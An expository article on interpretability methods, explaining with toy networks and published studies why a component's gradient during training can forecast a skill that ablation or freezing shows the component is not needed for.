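# Why a Neural Network Component's Gradient Can Predict Behaviour the Component Is Not Needed For

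## Gradients, weight changes, ablation and freezing

A neural network learns through many small corrections to its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Each correction is based on the gradient, which measures, for each weight, how fast the network's error would change if only that weight changed slightly. Researchers can compute the gradient separately for each part of a network and track it during training. If it rises or changes direction shortly before the network acquires a new ability, it could serve as an early warning. But a part's gradient can predict a behaviour that does not depend on that part, and researchers need different experiments to test for prediction and dependence.

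Consider a small language model that learns, about halfway through training, to continue repeated text. If "A B" appeared earlier and "A" appears again, the model predicts "B". The model contains attention heads, units that carry information from earlier tokens (words or pieces of words) to later ones. In repeated runs from the same starting weights, the gradient of one head begins to grow a thousand steps before the skill appears. When a researcher trains the model again with that head's weights frozen at their random starting values, the skill still appears at about the same step.

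A published experiment comes close to this invented case. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained a two-layer transformer (the network design behind most language models) to label a handwritten character by matching it to one of two labelled examples. All eight heads in the second layer became, to some degree, induction heads, which find an earlier match for the current token and copy what followed it. Head 3 did so first and most strongly, yet removing it from the finished network lowered accuracy by only about 1%. The team also retrained the network eight times from the same starting weights, each time with a different second-layer head as the only one switched on. Every head learned the task alone, though somewhat later than the full set had, and seven of the eight runs never had a working Head 3. The experiment differs from the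 invented case in two ways that matter. Its early signal was a pattern of attention, and the team switched heads off, whereas the invented researcher froze one.

### What happens in a training step

A component is a named part of a network whose effect researchers can measure separately. It can be an attention head, an MLP layer (a block that processes each position in the text independently), an embedding table (which turns tokens into lists of numbers) or a direction in the space of weights.

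The loss is the number that training is meant to reduce. For a language model, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over a batch of text. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.9 gives 0.11.

The gradient lists, for each weight, the rate at which the loss changes when that weight changes slightly from its current value and all other weights stay fixed. If one weight's entry is 0.5, raising that weight by 0.001 raises the loss by about 0.0005. A component's gradient is the list of entries for its own weights. It has a size (the square root of the sum of the squared entries) and a direction, and gradient motion is how both change over the steps of training. Because the gradient describes the effect of tiny changes, it may not predict the effect of deleting a component, which is a large change.

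An optimizer is the rule that converts gradients into changes of the weights. The simplest one subtracts a small multiple of the gradient:

new weight = old weight − η × gradient

where η is the learning rate. Many training runs add weight decay, which also shrinks each weight by a small fraction of itself:

new weight = old weight − η × gradient − η × λ × old weight

With a learning rate η = 0.01, a weight decay coefficient λ = 0.1, a gradient of 0.5 and a weight of 2, the gradient moves the weight by 0.005 and the decay moves it by 0.002. If the gradient is zero, the weight still shrinks by 0.002. Adam, the most common optimizer for language models, divides each weight's step by a running estimate of how large that weight's gradient has recently been, so if a component's gradients were ten times larger throughout training, its weights would move about as far.

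A component's parameter motion is the actual change in its weights. For the reasons just given, it can differ from gradient motion in both size and direction. The frozen head has no parameter motion, but the loss still has a gradient with respect to its weights, and that gradient can still rise before the skill appears. A rising gradient means that small changes to the head would now affect the loss more, but the network may still have other ways to lower the loss. *What Does Layer-Importance Reveal About Transformers and State-Space Models?* (2026) treats it as established that gradients, ablations and the size of weight updates measure different things, and there is no reason to expect the three to rank components in the same order.

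Most studies of training use checkpoints, which are copies of the weights that developers saved during training. Pythia, a family of language models built for this kind of research, has 154 checkpoints per model size. The difference between two successive checkpoints gives the net change in the parameters. Researchers can also recompute a gradient at any checkpoint by running a batch of text through the model. Checkpoints don't record what happened between them, which limits how precisely researchers can order two events. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) sampled about ten checkpoints from each of three models with roughly a billion active parameters and measured how varied each head's output was. For every induction head sampled from the final models, this measure had risen by the first checkpoint at which the head qualified as an induction head. For some heads, the rise may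 have first appeared at that same checkpoint, so the measure may not have given advance warning.

### Two things called prediction

A signal may predict what a network will learn later in training. Each training run is then one case, and success means predicting the step at which the behaviour appears. A signal may also predict what a trained network will do with the input it is processing. Each input is then one case, the weights are fixed, and success means, for example, predicting before the model writes anything that it will refuse a request.

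The usual tool for predicting a network's behaviour on the present input is a probe, a small classifier trained to read a property from the network's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. *Gradient detection*, as *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) describes it, also works on a given input, scoring an internal object by how sensitive some output is to it. That score is often a gradient with respect to activations, and it can differ from one input to the next. Training uses a gradient with respect to weights, averaged over a batch. A rise in this gradient during training may signal a new skill, but it gives no information about whether the model will use that skill on a particular request later, so success at one kind of prediction is not evidence of success at the other.

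### Four claims and their tests

Someone who reports that a component's gradient "matters" for a behaviour could mean any of four things.

| Claim | Test | What the test must specify |
|---|---|---|
| The signal predicts the behaviour | Forecasts on fresh training runs, some of which never acquire the behaviour | Lead time and false-alarm rate |
| The trained network needs the component | Ablation: remove the component's contribution from the finished network | What replaces the contribution, and what the comparison is |
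| The component has to learn for the network to acquire the behaviour | Freezing: hold the component's weights fixed while the rest trains | Which weights, and for how long |
| The component is enough for the behaviour | Induce the component's activity where the behaviour is absent, or switch off the alternatives | What else remains in place |

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) defines a fair test of prediction as one in which the forecaster sees a run only up to the present step and may raise one alarm. The lead time is the number of steps between the alarm and the behaviour's arrival, and the false-alarm rate is the share of runs that raise an alarm even though the behaviour never arrives. Howe trained 30 small transformers that differed only in their random seed, plus 15 controls that could not learn to copy repeated sequences because they had only one layer or their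 training text contained no repetition. The signal was an attention head that looks at the preceding token, a known building block of induction. It crossed its threshold a median of 975 steps before the copying skill arrived, about 15% of training, and none of the controls set off an alarm.

A rule based on the training loss ranked the 30 runs just as accurately, with a rank correlation of 0.977 in both cases. But its median lead was 50 steps, so it was detecting the skill as it arrived, which the correlation alone would not have shown. The controls revealed false alarms in a second artificial language that Howe built, in which the preceding token also helps with ordinary prediction. In that language, the head formed and the alarm went off in all ten of the control runs that could not learn to copy, because the head had become useful for something else. Howe's paper is a single-author preprint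 about one skill in small models, but the same problem applies to any precursor that can arise for more than one reason.

Few published signals have been tested this way. According to Barez, Wu and colleagues' survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), nearly all the evidence for early warning is retrospective, meaning that researchers study the finished mechanism, derive a measure from it, and then look for that measure in earlier checkpoints.

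**Necessity in the trained network.** A component is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour fails without it. This can depend on how the component is removed and how far the rest of the network can adapt, so both should be stated. Ablation allows very little adaptation because all the other weights stay fixed, although other components may still change their output in the same forward pass and partly compensate. Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero, while mean ablation replaces it with its average over many inputs. If later layers have come to rely on a large and nearly constant output, zeroing it can do damage that has little to do with the component's work on any particular input. Mean ablation keeps the constant part and removes only what varies. Some studies, including *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (2026), use both. Ablation results should also be compared with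 a baseline. Xu zeroes a candidate group of heads and compares the damage with that from zeroing random groups of the same size in the same layers.

Ablating a component of the finished network cannot show whether the network needed that component to learn. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) points out that interventions at test time show only whether a component is necessary at test time. The finished network may rely on a head that it could have learned to do without, or it may no longer need a component that mattered for a while during training.

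A network may still need a component even if it learns well with that component's weights frozen. Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, froze the query and key weights of every head at their random starting values. These weights determine which earlier tokens a head draws on. The team still trained the value weights, which shape what the head passes along. On a task that calls for induction heads, the partly frozen network reached 96.73% accuracy, against 99.99% for the ordinary one. A further variant fixed the attention pattern itself, so that it no longer depended on the input, and reached only 48.58%. In the partly frozen network, the heads' attention still changed during training because their inputs changed as the rest of the network trained. So the query and key weights did not have to learn, but the network did need attention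 that depends on the input. The frozen head in the invented case may likewise still take part in the finished skill. To find out, the researcher would also have to ablate it, or switch it off throughout training as Singh and colleagues did with theirs.

Temporary freezing can also test the order in which components must be learned. *Birth of a Transformer* (2023) froze some layers until step 300 and found that training the key and query matrices achieved nothing before the second layer's output matrix had been learned.

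Early signals are sometimes necessary for later behaviour. Chen and colleagues trained BERT, a language model that fills in missing words, and saw attention heads abruptly begin to link words to their grammatical relatives. Shortly afterwards, the model improved on a grammar test. When the team added a penalty to the loss that discouraged such attention, this improvement did not occur. The penalty applied to the whole network, so no other head could take over, whereas other heads in the character-labelling network could replace Head 3. This difference probably explains much of why the two studies had different results. A claim that a component is necessary is therefore incomplete without a description of what the rest of the network was allowed to do.

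A component is sufficient for a behaviour if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active. Barez and colleagues describe the standard test, which copies the component's activity from a run on an informative input into a run on an uninformative one and checks whether the behaviour follows. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports a version of this test for training. When the experimenters adjusted the attention of a few heads by hand in the checkpoint just before a skill emerged, the skill appeared. The rest of that checkpoint must already have been able to use the corrected attention, so those heads were sufficient then, but perhaps not earlier in training.

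Sufficiency and necessity are independent. When several components can do the same work, each may be sufficient without any of them being necessary. For example, head 3 alone solves the character task with about 98% accuracy, and the remaining heads do about as well without it.

### Presence, causal relevance and causal role

The four tests provide different kinds of knowledge about a component. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) distinguish these kinds for the study of networks' internal computations in general, in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. Information is present in a component if a probe can recover it, even if the network doesn't use it. A component is causally relevant if intervening on it changes the behaviour. Its causal role is the operation it performs, and the same intervention effect can be consistent with several accounts of that operation.

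The paper's example from neuroscience is closely relevant to ablation and freezing. If researchers suddenly silence a certain song region in a zebra finch's brain, the bird's singing breaks down at once, but if they destroy the region permanently, the bird recovers after a period of impairment. The sudden intervention disrupts downstream circuits that have had no time to adjust. Ablating a component of a trained network resembles the silencing, whereas a network trained from the start without the component has had enough time to adjust.

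If a component's gradient rises before a skill appears, the gradient contains information about the coming skill, but this does not show that the component helps cause it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) explains why. If activations in some layer predict that a model will refuse a request, the layer may be producing the refusal, or an earlier layer may be influencing both. Observation alone cannot distinguish these two cases. Similarly, a head's gradient may predict a skill because the head and the skill both respond to some third change in the network.

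A component can also emerge along with a skill without being necessary for it. A course page from the Bau Lab, an interpretability research group, suggests to students that a circuit which forms when a capability emerges is "likely necessary" for it. That is a reasonable way to pick candidates for ablation, which the same page teaches, but the inference fails for Head 3, which emerged along with the skill and before its neighbours but was not necessary for it.

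If freezing a head delays a copying skill by two thousand steps, that result does not establish the head's causal role. The head might do the copying itself or prepare the input for another head that does. A further experiment could distinguish these possibilities by measuring the other head's attention during the delay.

### Surface-level and structural signals

A surface-level signal is a measured quantity that accompanies a behaviour, but that a researcher can change or remove without changing the behaviour. A structural signal is part of the process that produces the behaviour, so changing it changes the behaviour. Neither term is standard. Chen and colleagues call attention patterns "surface-level" when describing how they measure them, but then show that suppressing those patterns blocks the grammatical skill, so the patterns are structural by the definition used here.

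*CascadeFormer* (2026) uses "structure" in yet another sense, to mean how gradient information flows through a network's layers, as opposed to the gradient's size. Later layers in a transformer tend to have small gradients and to be redundant. In a rare direct intervention on a gradient signal, the experimenters rescaled the gradients during training until every layer's had the same size. This did not make the later layers more important and made their contribution worse, so gradient size was only a surface-level sign of redundancy in this experiment.

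Whether a gradient counts as surface-level depends on the test as well as on the signal. In the invented case, the head's gradient is surface-level with respect to acquisition, because the model learned to copy on time with the head frozen. Its status with respect to the finished network is unknown, because the original model, in which the head was free to learn, may have come to depend on the head. If so, ablating the head could destroy the skill. The gradient would then be a good guide to which head ends up copying, even though it is a poor guide to whether the model learns to copy.

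## Why a component can have a large gradient and not be needed

A gradient predicts how a small step will change the loss. For one training step, the prediction is a sum over all the weights:

change in loss ≈ Σ (gradient of weight i × change in weight i)

Suppose a network has two weights with gradients of −1 and 0.5, and a step raises the first by 0.1 and lowers the second by 0.05. Multiplying each gradient by the change in its weight gives −0.1 and −0.025, so the loss should fall by about 0.125. This first-order estimate treats the slope of the loss as constant over the whole step.

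In plain gradient descent, each weight moves by −η × its gradient, so to first order it contributes −η × gradient² to the change in loss. A component's share of the fall in loss is therefore proportional to the squared size of its gradient, and a component with a large gradient accounts for much of the improvement in that step. But this share doesn't show whether the network could have improved without the component.

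### Two weights that share the work

A network with two weights, a and b, can show the difference. It multiplies its input x by (a + b), and the correct output is x, so it has learned the task once a + b = 1. For x = 1, the loss is ½(a + b − 1)². Both weights start at zero, and the learning rate is 0.1.

Only the sum of the weights affects the output, so both weights always have the same gradient, a + b − 1, which starts at −1. The first step raises each weight by 0.1. The first-order formula predicts that this will reduce the loss by 0.2, but the loss falls by only 0.18, from 0.50 to 0.32, because the slope becomes gentler as the weights move. The weights keep changing by equal amounts until both reach 0.5.

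If we freeze a at zero, the weight b rises to 1 and the network still learns the task. It therefore doesn't need a, although it learns more slowly without it. After ten steps, the error (the distance of a + b from 1) is 0.35, compared with 0.11 in the ordinary run. The error takes 22 steps to fall below 0.1, instead of 11.

Removing a after ordinary training cuts the output to half its correct value, because b is still 0.5 and is not trained further. With more training, b would rise to 1 and restore the correct output. The ablation therefore shows that this particular trained network depends on a, even though the freezing experiment shows that the network can learn the task without it.

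A component can also matter more for learning a task reliably than for performing it afterwards. In *Von Economo neurons enable reliable social skill acquisition*, Keskin (2026) trained spiking networks, whose units communicate in discrete pulses, to sort input patterns into two classes. Each network had 2,000 recurrently connected neurons plus 40 that linked the input directly to the output. 49 of 50 networks learned the task with the direct neurons, and 35 of 50 learned it without them. When Keskin removed the direct neurons from 20 trained networks, one fell from 98.9% accuracy to 62.0%, but 16 performed as well as before.

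The size of that effect is uncertain, because all 13 networks in another batch learned without ever having the direct neurons. Keskin's single-author preprint also lacks a control with plain input-to-output connections, so any direct route might have helped as much.

### Credit along the path that training took

*LCA* (Lan, Liu and colleagues, 2019) uses the first-order formula to measure how much each weight contributes to learning. Its method, Loss Change Allocation, multiplies each weight's gradient by that weight's movement at every training step. A negative product means the movement helped lower the loss, and a positive product means it helped raise it. The product is zero for a weight that has a gradient but doesn't move, and for a weight that moves while its gradient is zero. Researchers can add up the products for a layer or for all of training, and the total over all weights should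 equal the actual change in the loss.

The plain first-order formula does not predict the fall in the loss accurately. On ResNet-20, a small image classifier, it overstated the total fall by about 1,190%. The team therefore computed the gradient at the start, middle and end of each training step, and averaged the three values with four times as much weight on the middle one. This cut the error to about 0.03%. In the first step of the two-weight example, the three gradients are −1, −0.9 and −0.8, their weighted average is −0.9, and the predicted fall is exactly 0.18.

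In an average training step, only 50.66% of ResNet-20's weights helped reduce the loss, and individual weights kept switching between helping and hurting. A weight's gradient changed sign about once every 9.5 steps. A weight with a large gradient at one checkpoint may therefore be one that overshoots its best value and comes back, contributing little over the whole run.

Even a perfectly accurate allocation of credit describes only the path that training took. In the two-weight network, the loss falls by 0.5 in total, and by symmetry each weight gets credit for 0.25. If a had moved to 0.5 first and b had followed, the total would have been the same, because it depends only on where training starts and ends, but a would have received credit for 0.375 and b for only 0.125.

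Freezing a component changes the path training takes and often the final parameters too. With a frozen, b gets the full credit of 0.5, and the final loss is the same as in the ordinary run. So a's credit of 0.25 in the ordinary run doesn't measure how much higher the final loss would have been without a. We can't tell from the record of the ordinary run that the loss would have been the same.

Lan and colleagues ran into the same problem with real layers. In ResNet-20, the first and last layers consistently hurt, meaning that their total credit over training was positive. Freezing the first layer at its random starting weights stopped it from hurting, but the other layers helped less and the final loss did not improve. Freezing the last layer also made its neighbours help less, but the final loss improved. In AllCNN, another image classifier, the last layer also hurt, but freezing it made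 the final loss worse. Credit was positive in all three cases, so its sign did not show how freezing the layer would affect the final loss, and the team had to run the experiments to find out.

Credit can also move from one layer to another. The team suspected that ResNet-20's last layer hurt because its updates lagged behind changes in the rest of the network. They reduced its momentum, the setting that makes an optimizer continue in the direction of earlier gradients, so that its updates relied on more recent information. The last layer then began to help, and when they reduced its momentum enough, the neighbouring layers began to hurt.

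The same issue arises when researchers estimate how much a single training example influenced a model. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) describes the exact effect as a sum along a path of models from the original training set-up to an altered one. The common first-order estimate uses only the slope at the original model. In both problems, researchers have to specify the alternative before asking how much something contributed.

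### A small change and a large one

The two-weight network also shows how badly a gradient can predict the effect of a change as large as ablation. The exact damage from setting a to zero is

rise in loss = −gradient × a + ½a²

The first term is the first-order prediction, and the second comes from the curvature of the loss. As training finishes, the gradient and the first term approach zero, but the second term remains.

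| Training step | Size of a's gradient | Rise in loss if a becomes zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.167 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.148 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 0.128 |

The gradient is largest at the start, when ablating *a* does nothing because *a* is already zero. By step 20 the gradient has almost vanished, but removing *a* would do considerable damage. A researcher who ranked components by gradient size near the end of training would therefore put *a* near the bottom, even though the network needs it. A component the network doesn't need can have a large gradient for the same reason, which is that the slope of the loss at one point doesn't determine the loss at a distant point.

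Researchers can also test changes between these extremes. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) counts a part of a network as unimportant for an input to the extent that removing it, partly or fully, leaves the output unchanged. The output must also stay the same when researchers remove several unimportant parts together, by different amounts. This is a stricter test than ablating one part at a time, because two parts that can replace each other may both seem unimportant until researchers remove both.

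### A weight that follows another

In the two-weight network, the weight a produces at least part of the behaviour. A component's gradient can also predict a behaviour before it appears, even if the component contributes nothing to that behaviour.

In a second small network, a weight *a* is trained towards a target of 1, with loss ½(*a* − 1)². Another weight, *c*, is trained to copy *a*, with loss ½(*c* − *a*)², but the training procedure blocks this second loss from influencing *a*. Both weights start at zero and have a learning rate of 0.1. The behaviour occurs when *a* passes 0.9.

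After t steps, a equals 1 − 0.9^t. The size of c's gradient is the distance between c and a, which works out as

0.1 × t × 0.9^(t−1)

This distance grows at first because a changes faster than c, then shrinks as a slows down and c catches up. It peaks at 0.39 in steps 9 and 10, about 12 steps before the behaviour appears at step 22, when a first passes 0.9. An observer can recognise the peak only once the gradient starts to fall, at step 11, which still leaves 11 steps of warning.

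Freezing or removing c does not change a, so by the definitions used here, c's gradient is a surface-level signal for both acquisition and the finished network. But freezing c does change the signal. If c is held at zero, the size of its gradient equals a, so it rises steadily towards 1 and never peaks. A researcher who saw the peak disappear might wrongly conclude that they had prevented the behaviour it predicted.

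The forecast also depends on conditions unrelated to the behaviour. If c learned five times faster, its gradient would peak at step 3 and the lead time would grow to 19 steps, although a would learn as before. If a stopped learning after step 12, at a value of 0.72, the peak would already have appeared but the behaviour would never arrive. A lead time measured in one training set-up may therefore be wrong in another.

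The weight c does lower the total loss, because copying a is part of what training rewards. Similarly, a component with a large gradient in a real network always affects the loss somewhere, but it may do so through text or tasks unrelated to the behaviour under study.

### What separates gradients from need in real networks

For a weight in an ordinary layer, the gradient on one input is the activation entering the weight multiplied by an error signal passed back from the loss. Earlier layers can change the activation, and later layers or a higher loss can change the error signal. The gradient can therefore grow even when the weight and the network's dependence on it stay the same.

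One reason is a common cause, such as an upstream change that gives several components new information at once. Lan and colleagues found that learning in different layers often peaks at the same step. In a three-layer network that classifies handwritten digits, they marked the 20 steps at which each layer contributed most to learning each digit. On average, 9.4 of these peaks coincided across all three layers. When they randomly shifted each layer's record by up to two steps, the average fell to 0.4. A shared cause, such as the contents of the latest training batch, would explain this pattern, although the experiment did not identify one. If there was one, a peak in the first layer would be good evidence of progress in the third without having caused it.

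Redundancy has a similar effect. When several components can lower the same part of the loss, each receives a gradient for it, as a and b do. *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* proposes that first-order scores overvalue some heads because they are high for every member of a redundant group and don't account for how the others would compensate if it were removed. The paper calls this a hypothesis, since it did not track how these groups formed during training.

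In *A Closer Look at Parameter Contributions*, Vázquez, Celikkanat and colleagues (2022) applied Loss Change Allocation to transformers they had trained to fill in missing words, predict the next word or translate. Heads in the same layer often received almost equal credit, which they took as evidence of redundancy. No layer as a whole hurt training, unlike in ResNet-20, so the pattern of credit may depend on the task and the type of network.

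Equal credit is weak evidence of redundancy, though. In a network that multiplies its input by a × b instead of a + b, with both weights starting at 0.5, the weights again move identically, this time to 1, and share the credit equally. But setting either weight to zero now makes the output zero. The credit is split evenly in both networks, so only ablation distinguishes them.

The size of a component's gradient also depends on its position in the architecture. Transformers have residual connections, which add a block's input to its output and give error signals a more direct route back to earlier layers. *A Reproducibility Study of Partial Residual Ablations in Pre-LN Transformers* (2026) removed some or all of these connections in three variants of a small transformer. From step 300 onwards, the recorded gradient in the first layer rounded to zero in all three variants, but not in the full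 network. According to the study, this difference alone does not explain why the altered networks trained badly. Gradients can vary widely between layers even in an intact transformer. In the sorting networks of *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, the second layer's gradient was about three times the last layer's.

Rescaling a network's weights can change their gradients without changing the network's behaviour. Suppose two successive layers are separated by a ReLU, a function that sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones alone. Doubling the first layer's weights and halving the second's leaves every output unchanged. But it halves the first layer's gradient and doubles the second's, so the ratio between them changes by a factor of four. Differences in raw gradient size between layers therefore partly reflect arbitrary choices of scale. Lan and colleagues use the same example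 to criticise Fisher information, another measure of how sensitive a model is to its weights.

With the Adam optimizer, gradient size is also a poor guide to how far a parameter moves. Defazio (2025) points out in *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training* that, after an initial period, each Adam step depends on little more than the gradient's sign. As a result, a weight whose gradient is ten times another's gets only about ten times the credit with Adam, compared with a hundred times in plain gradient descent.

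Weight decay can make gradients grow even when the network is learning nothing new. Defazio studied a language model with 120 million parameters, trained on 200 billion tokens. The size of its overall gradient more than doubled towards the end of training. He traced the increase to an interaction between weight decay, normalisation layers and the learning-rate schedule.

A normalisation layer rescales the values that pass through it to a standard size, so doubling all the weights just before it makes no difference to its output. The gradient for those weights must then be at right angles to the weights themselves. A step at right angles always makes the list of weights slightly longer (in the sense of Pythagoras's theorem), while weight decay makes it shorter. The two effects balance when

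size of gradient ÷ size of weights = √(2λ/η)

where λ is the weight decay coefficient and η the learning rate, as before. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training, which raises this ratio. Cutting η to a quarter, for example, doubles the value at which the two effects balance. The actual ratio lags behind because a lower learning rate also slows the adjustment.

Defazio tested the explanation by reducing weight decay in proportion to the learning rate. This largely removed the late increase in the language model's gradient and also lowered the loss. The formula assumes that a normalisation layer directly follows the weights, which is only roughly true of transformers. In an image classifier, a slower increase remained after the correction. Weight decay can also matter in training without a conventional schedule. *ScheduleFree+* (2026), which develops such a method,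 reports that the gradient more than doubled with a weight decay of 0.05 but was more stable with 0.002. A monitor that treated any rise in gradient size as a warning could raise a false alarm in such runs.

High loss can also enlarge gradients throughout a network. Keskin expected that removing the direct neurons would weaken the gradient in the recurrent part of the spiking network. Instead, the early gradient there was 1.52 times as large on average over ten pairs of networks. Keskin interprets this to mean that the loss stayed high without the direct route and produced large but uninformative gradients everywhere. One network in this comparison failed to learn, and its early gradient was almost the same as its successful counterpart's. The two-weight network behaves similarly. After ten steps, a's gradient is 0.35 if a is frozen but 0.11 if a is free to learn. The gradient is larger in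 the frozen case because more error remains, and b can remove that error without a.

Gradients that point in opposite directions can also hide learning. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) splits the change in loss along chosen directions in weight space and groups examples whose losses changed in similar ways. Some groups improved suddenly along a direction even though their ordinary loss curves were smooth. Along one direction, the loss for phrases that rename a noun moved the opposite way from the loss for similar phrases, such as items in a list. Averaging over both kinds of phrase would partly cancel these changes, so a component can have a small average gradient while learning a lot about particular inputs.

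### How training builds features the next token doesn't need

A language model learns by predicting the next token, but its activations often contain information that doesn't help it make that prediction. In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) trace this information to different parts of the training gradient. Their method explains how a component can receive a large gradient for work unrelated to the model's immediate output.

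The method starts from the activations at one layer and one position in the text. Error signals can reach the model's weights by three kinds of path:

- The direct path runs from the prediction of the very next token back through the chosen activations.
- The pre-cached path also runs through these activations, but starts from predictions further on in the text. Later attention heads can read information from earlier positions, so training can reward the model for preparing it in advance.
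- The shared path bypasses the chosen activations. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so learning to compute something where it is useful can make the model compute it elsewhere too. Rofin and colleagues call this circuit sharing.

When a model reads "keys" in the phrase "the keys to the cabinet are", knowing that the noun is plural does little to help it predict "to", but helps it predict "are" several words later. That later benefit gives a pre-cached signal. In other text, a plural noun may come directly before its verb, so detecting the plural helps the model predict the next word. The same weights then also detect the plural at "keys", whether or not anything uses the result.

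To separate these parts, the team recomputes the gradient while blocking error signals from passing back through the chosen activations. Whatever remains is the shared part. The amount that disappears from the next token's loss is the direct part, and the amount that disappears from the losses of later tokens is the pre-cached part. The decomposition is exact:

total gradient = direct part + pre-cached part + shared part

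Rofin and colleagues also blocked some of these paths throughout training to test whether the network can learn without them. To remove pre-caching, they stopped error signals from flowing back through attention to earlier positions. To remove circuit sharing, they used separate weights for the early and late positions in a sequence.

In one task, the first half of each sequence was random tokens, and the second half contained the tokens that had most often followed the token "A" in the first half. During the first half, knowing whether the preceding token was "A" could not help the model predict the next token, which was random. Ordinary two-layer transformers still learned to represent whether the preceding token was "A". Probes recovered this feature much less reliably when both pre-caching and circuit sharing were blocked, and more reliably when either was allowed. Models without pre-caching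 also failed to learn the task. For this task, the pre-cached gradient is therefore a structural signal, even though the feature it builds doesn't help predict the next token in the first half.

To see which part of the gradient built a feature, the team reran training with the same random seed and data order. At each step, they measured how far each part moved the feature towards its value in the finished model, and added up the results. They also tracked Adam's running averages separately for each part, so that the three contributions summed to the step the optimizer took. Like Loss Change Allocation, this procedure assigns credit within the training run that took place. Evidence about what happens when part of the gradient is absent comes from the runs with blocked paths.

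The researchers applied the method to a transformer trained on randomly generated games of Othello. The model only has to predict legal moves, and some squares have no effect on which moves are legal next. For those squares, the direct influence was indistinguishable from zero, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.69 to 2.74. The pre-cached influence (0.55 to 3.05) and the shared influence (2.93 to 9.91) were both positive. This explains why probes can recover these squares from the model's activations, though less accurately than the squares that matter for the next move. One therefore can't infer that the model's next move depends on every square just because its gradients build a representation of the whole board.

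The balance between the paths varies with the feature. In small models trained on children's stories, blocking pre-caching raised the loss from 2.53 to 3.29, but probes for parts of speech and grammatical relations performed about as well as before. A feature tracking a token's position in the original story relied more on pre-caching. The influence of pre-caching on this feature became noticeable only partway through training, which may be when a new circuit formed.

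Retracing the training of a large model would take too much computation, so the team used an approximation for Gemma 2, a language model from Google. They removed a feature at one position and compared the effect on all later predictions with the effect on the next one. The ratio of the two effects estimates how strongly training favours the feature for later use, but only near the finished model, not at earlier stages of training. Features connected with code and formal structure were more likely than others to have an extremely high or low ratio.

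To test whether the features with high ratios were also the ones that best revealed upcoming tokens, Rofin and colleagues then trained a linear predictor to guess tokens up to five places further ahead from the model's current activations. The predictor tended to rely less on the features with high ratios, although removing those features had the larger effect on later output. They conclude that the model's activations reveal future tokens mainly because neighbouring positions need similar features, not because the model prepares information for later use.

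## Evidence from removing components of trained networks

The two-weight examples show that a component's gradient can fail to predict the damage from removing it, but they don't show how often this happens in networks that learn real tasks. In the 2026 study *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, Donald Ye measured both quantities in small transformers.

### Gradient size compared with ablation damage

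Ye trained transformers with four layers and four attention heads per layer, some to reverse a sequence of tokens and others to sort one, with up to ten random seeds. Ye studied 20 components in each network, apparently the 16 heads and four MLP layers, and compared the size of each component's gradient with the accuracy the network lost when that component was ablated.

We can compare the two measures using a rank correlation, which is 1 if both put the components in the same order, around 0 if the orders are unrelated, and −1 if they are opposite. On the reversal task, the correlation was 0.72, so gradient size was a fair guide to which components mattered. On sorting, a harder task in which each token's place depends on all the others, the correlation was only 0.27, and in one seed it was −0.18.

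Gradients overestimated the importance of components in early layers and underestimated it in late layers. Ye calls the overestimated components Gradient Bloats and the underestimated ones Hidden Heroes, and suggests that the early layers extract features while the late layers do the main computation.

With 20 components, the correlation between two unrelated rankings varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.23. A value of −0.18 in one seed is therefore no evidence that the gradient ranking was inverted. An average of 0.27 over ten seeds is harder to attribute to chance. Gradient size was probably a weak guide to importance on sorting, which is a milder conclusion than the "systematic inversion" Ye describes.

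The results of removing whole groups of components also fit the milder conclusion. On sorting, accuracy fell by 25.4 points when Ye removed the high-gradient group and by 13.9 points when Ye removed the low-gradient group. The high-gradient group therefore mattered more, as its gradients would suggest, but the low-gradient group still mattered, and discarding it because of its gradients would have been a mistake. The abstract reports a loss of 36.4% (± 22.8%) from removing the Hidden Heroes, measured on sequences unlike those in training, but doesn't name the task. This loss is far above the 13.9 points for sorting, so it must come from reversal or a different test.

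Ye attributes the overrated gradients to redundancy. Removing high-gradient heads from the sorting networks one at a time cost 3.1 points on average, while removing them together cost 43.8 points. Ye describes the joint loss as 14 times what the individual results predict. But 3.1 points is the cost of losing one head, and losing several heads should cost several times as much even if they have nothing to do with each other. Ye classed 35 heads as high-gradient over the ten seeds, or 3.5 per network. If the joint test removed all of them, simple addition predicts a loss of about 11 points, and the actual loss was about four times as large. (The 43.8 points also exceed the 25.4 points from the group comparison, so the two tests presumably differed in what they removed or how they measured accuracy.)

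Some of the remaining excess may come from measuring accuracy. A network outputs the token with the highest score, so lowering the correct token's score doesn't affect accuracy until another token overtakes it. Suppose the correct token leads by 2.5 and each of three heads contributes 1 to that lead. Removing any one or two heads leaves the answer right, but removing all three makes it wrong. No head compensates for another here, and measuring the lead instead would show that removing each head lowers it by exactly 1.

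The February 2026 abstract of Ye's paper claimed that removing the high-gradient components can improve generalisation. The May version replaced this claim with a report of the 14-fold joint damage, but it still describes the components' functional impact as negligible. These two statements are consistent only if "impact" means the effect of removing one component at a time, because removing the whole group causes a loss of 25.4 points.

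The study also measures gradients at only one checkpoint, so it does not show how they change during training. A late-layer component might have had a large gradient while it was learning and a small one once it had finished, as in the two-weight network. Heads can also lose a role they had earlier in training. Ye's results are therefore a reason not to rank the parts of a trained network by gradient alone. Testing whether a rise in some component's gradient would have predicted the sorting skill would require measurements from many checkpoints.

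### How a network makes up for a missing head

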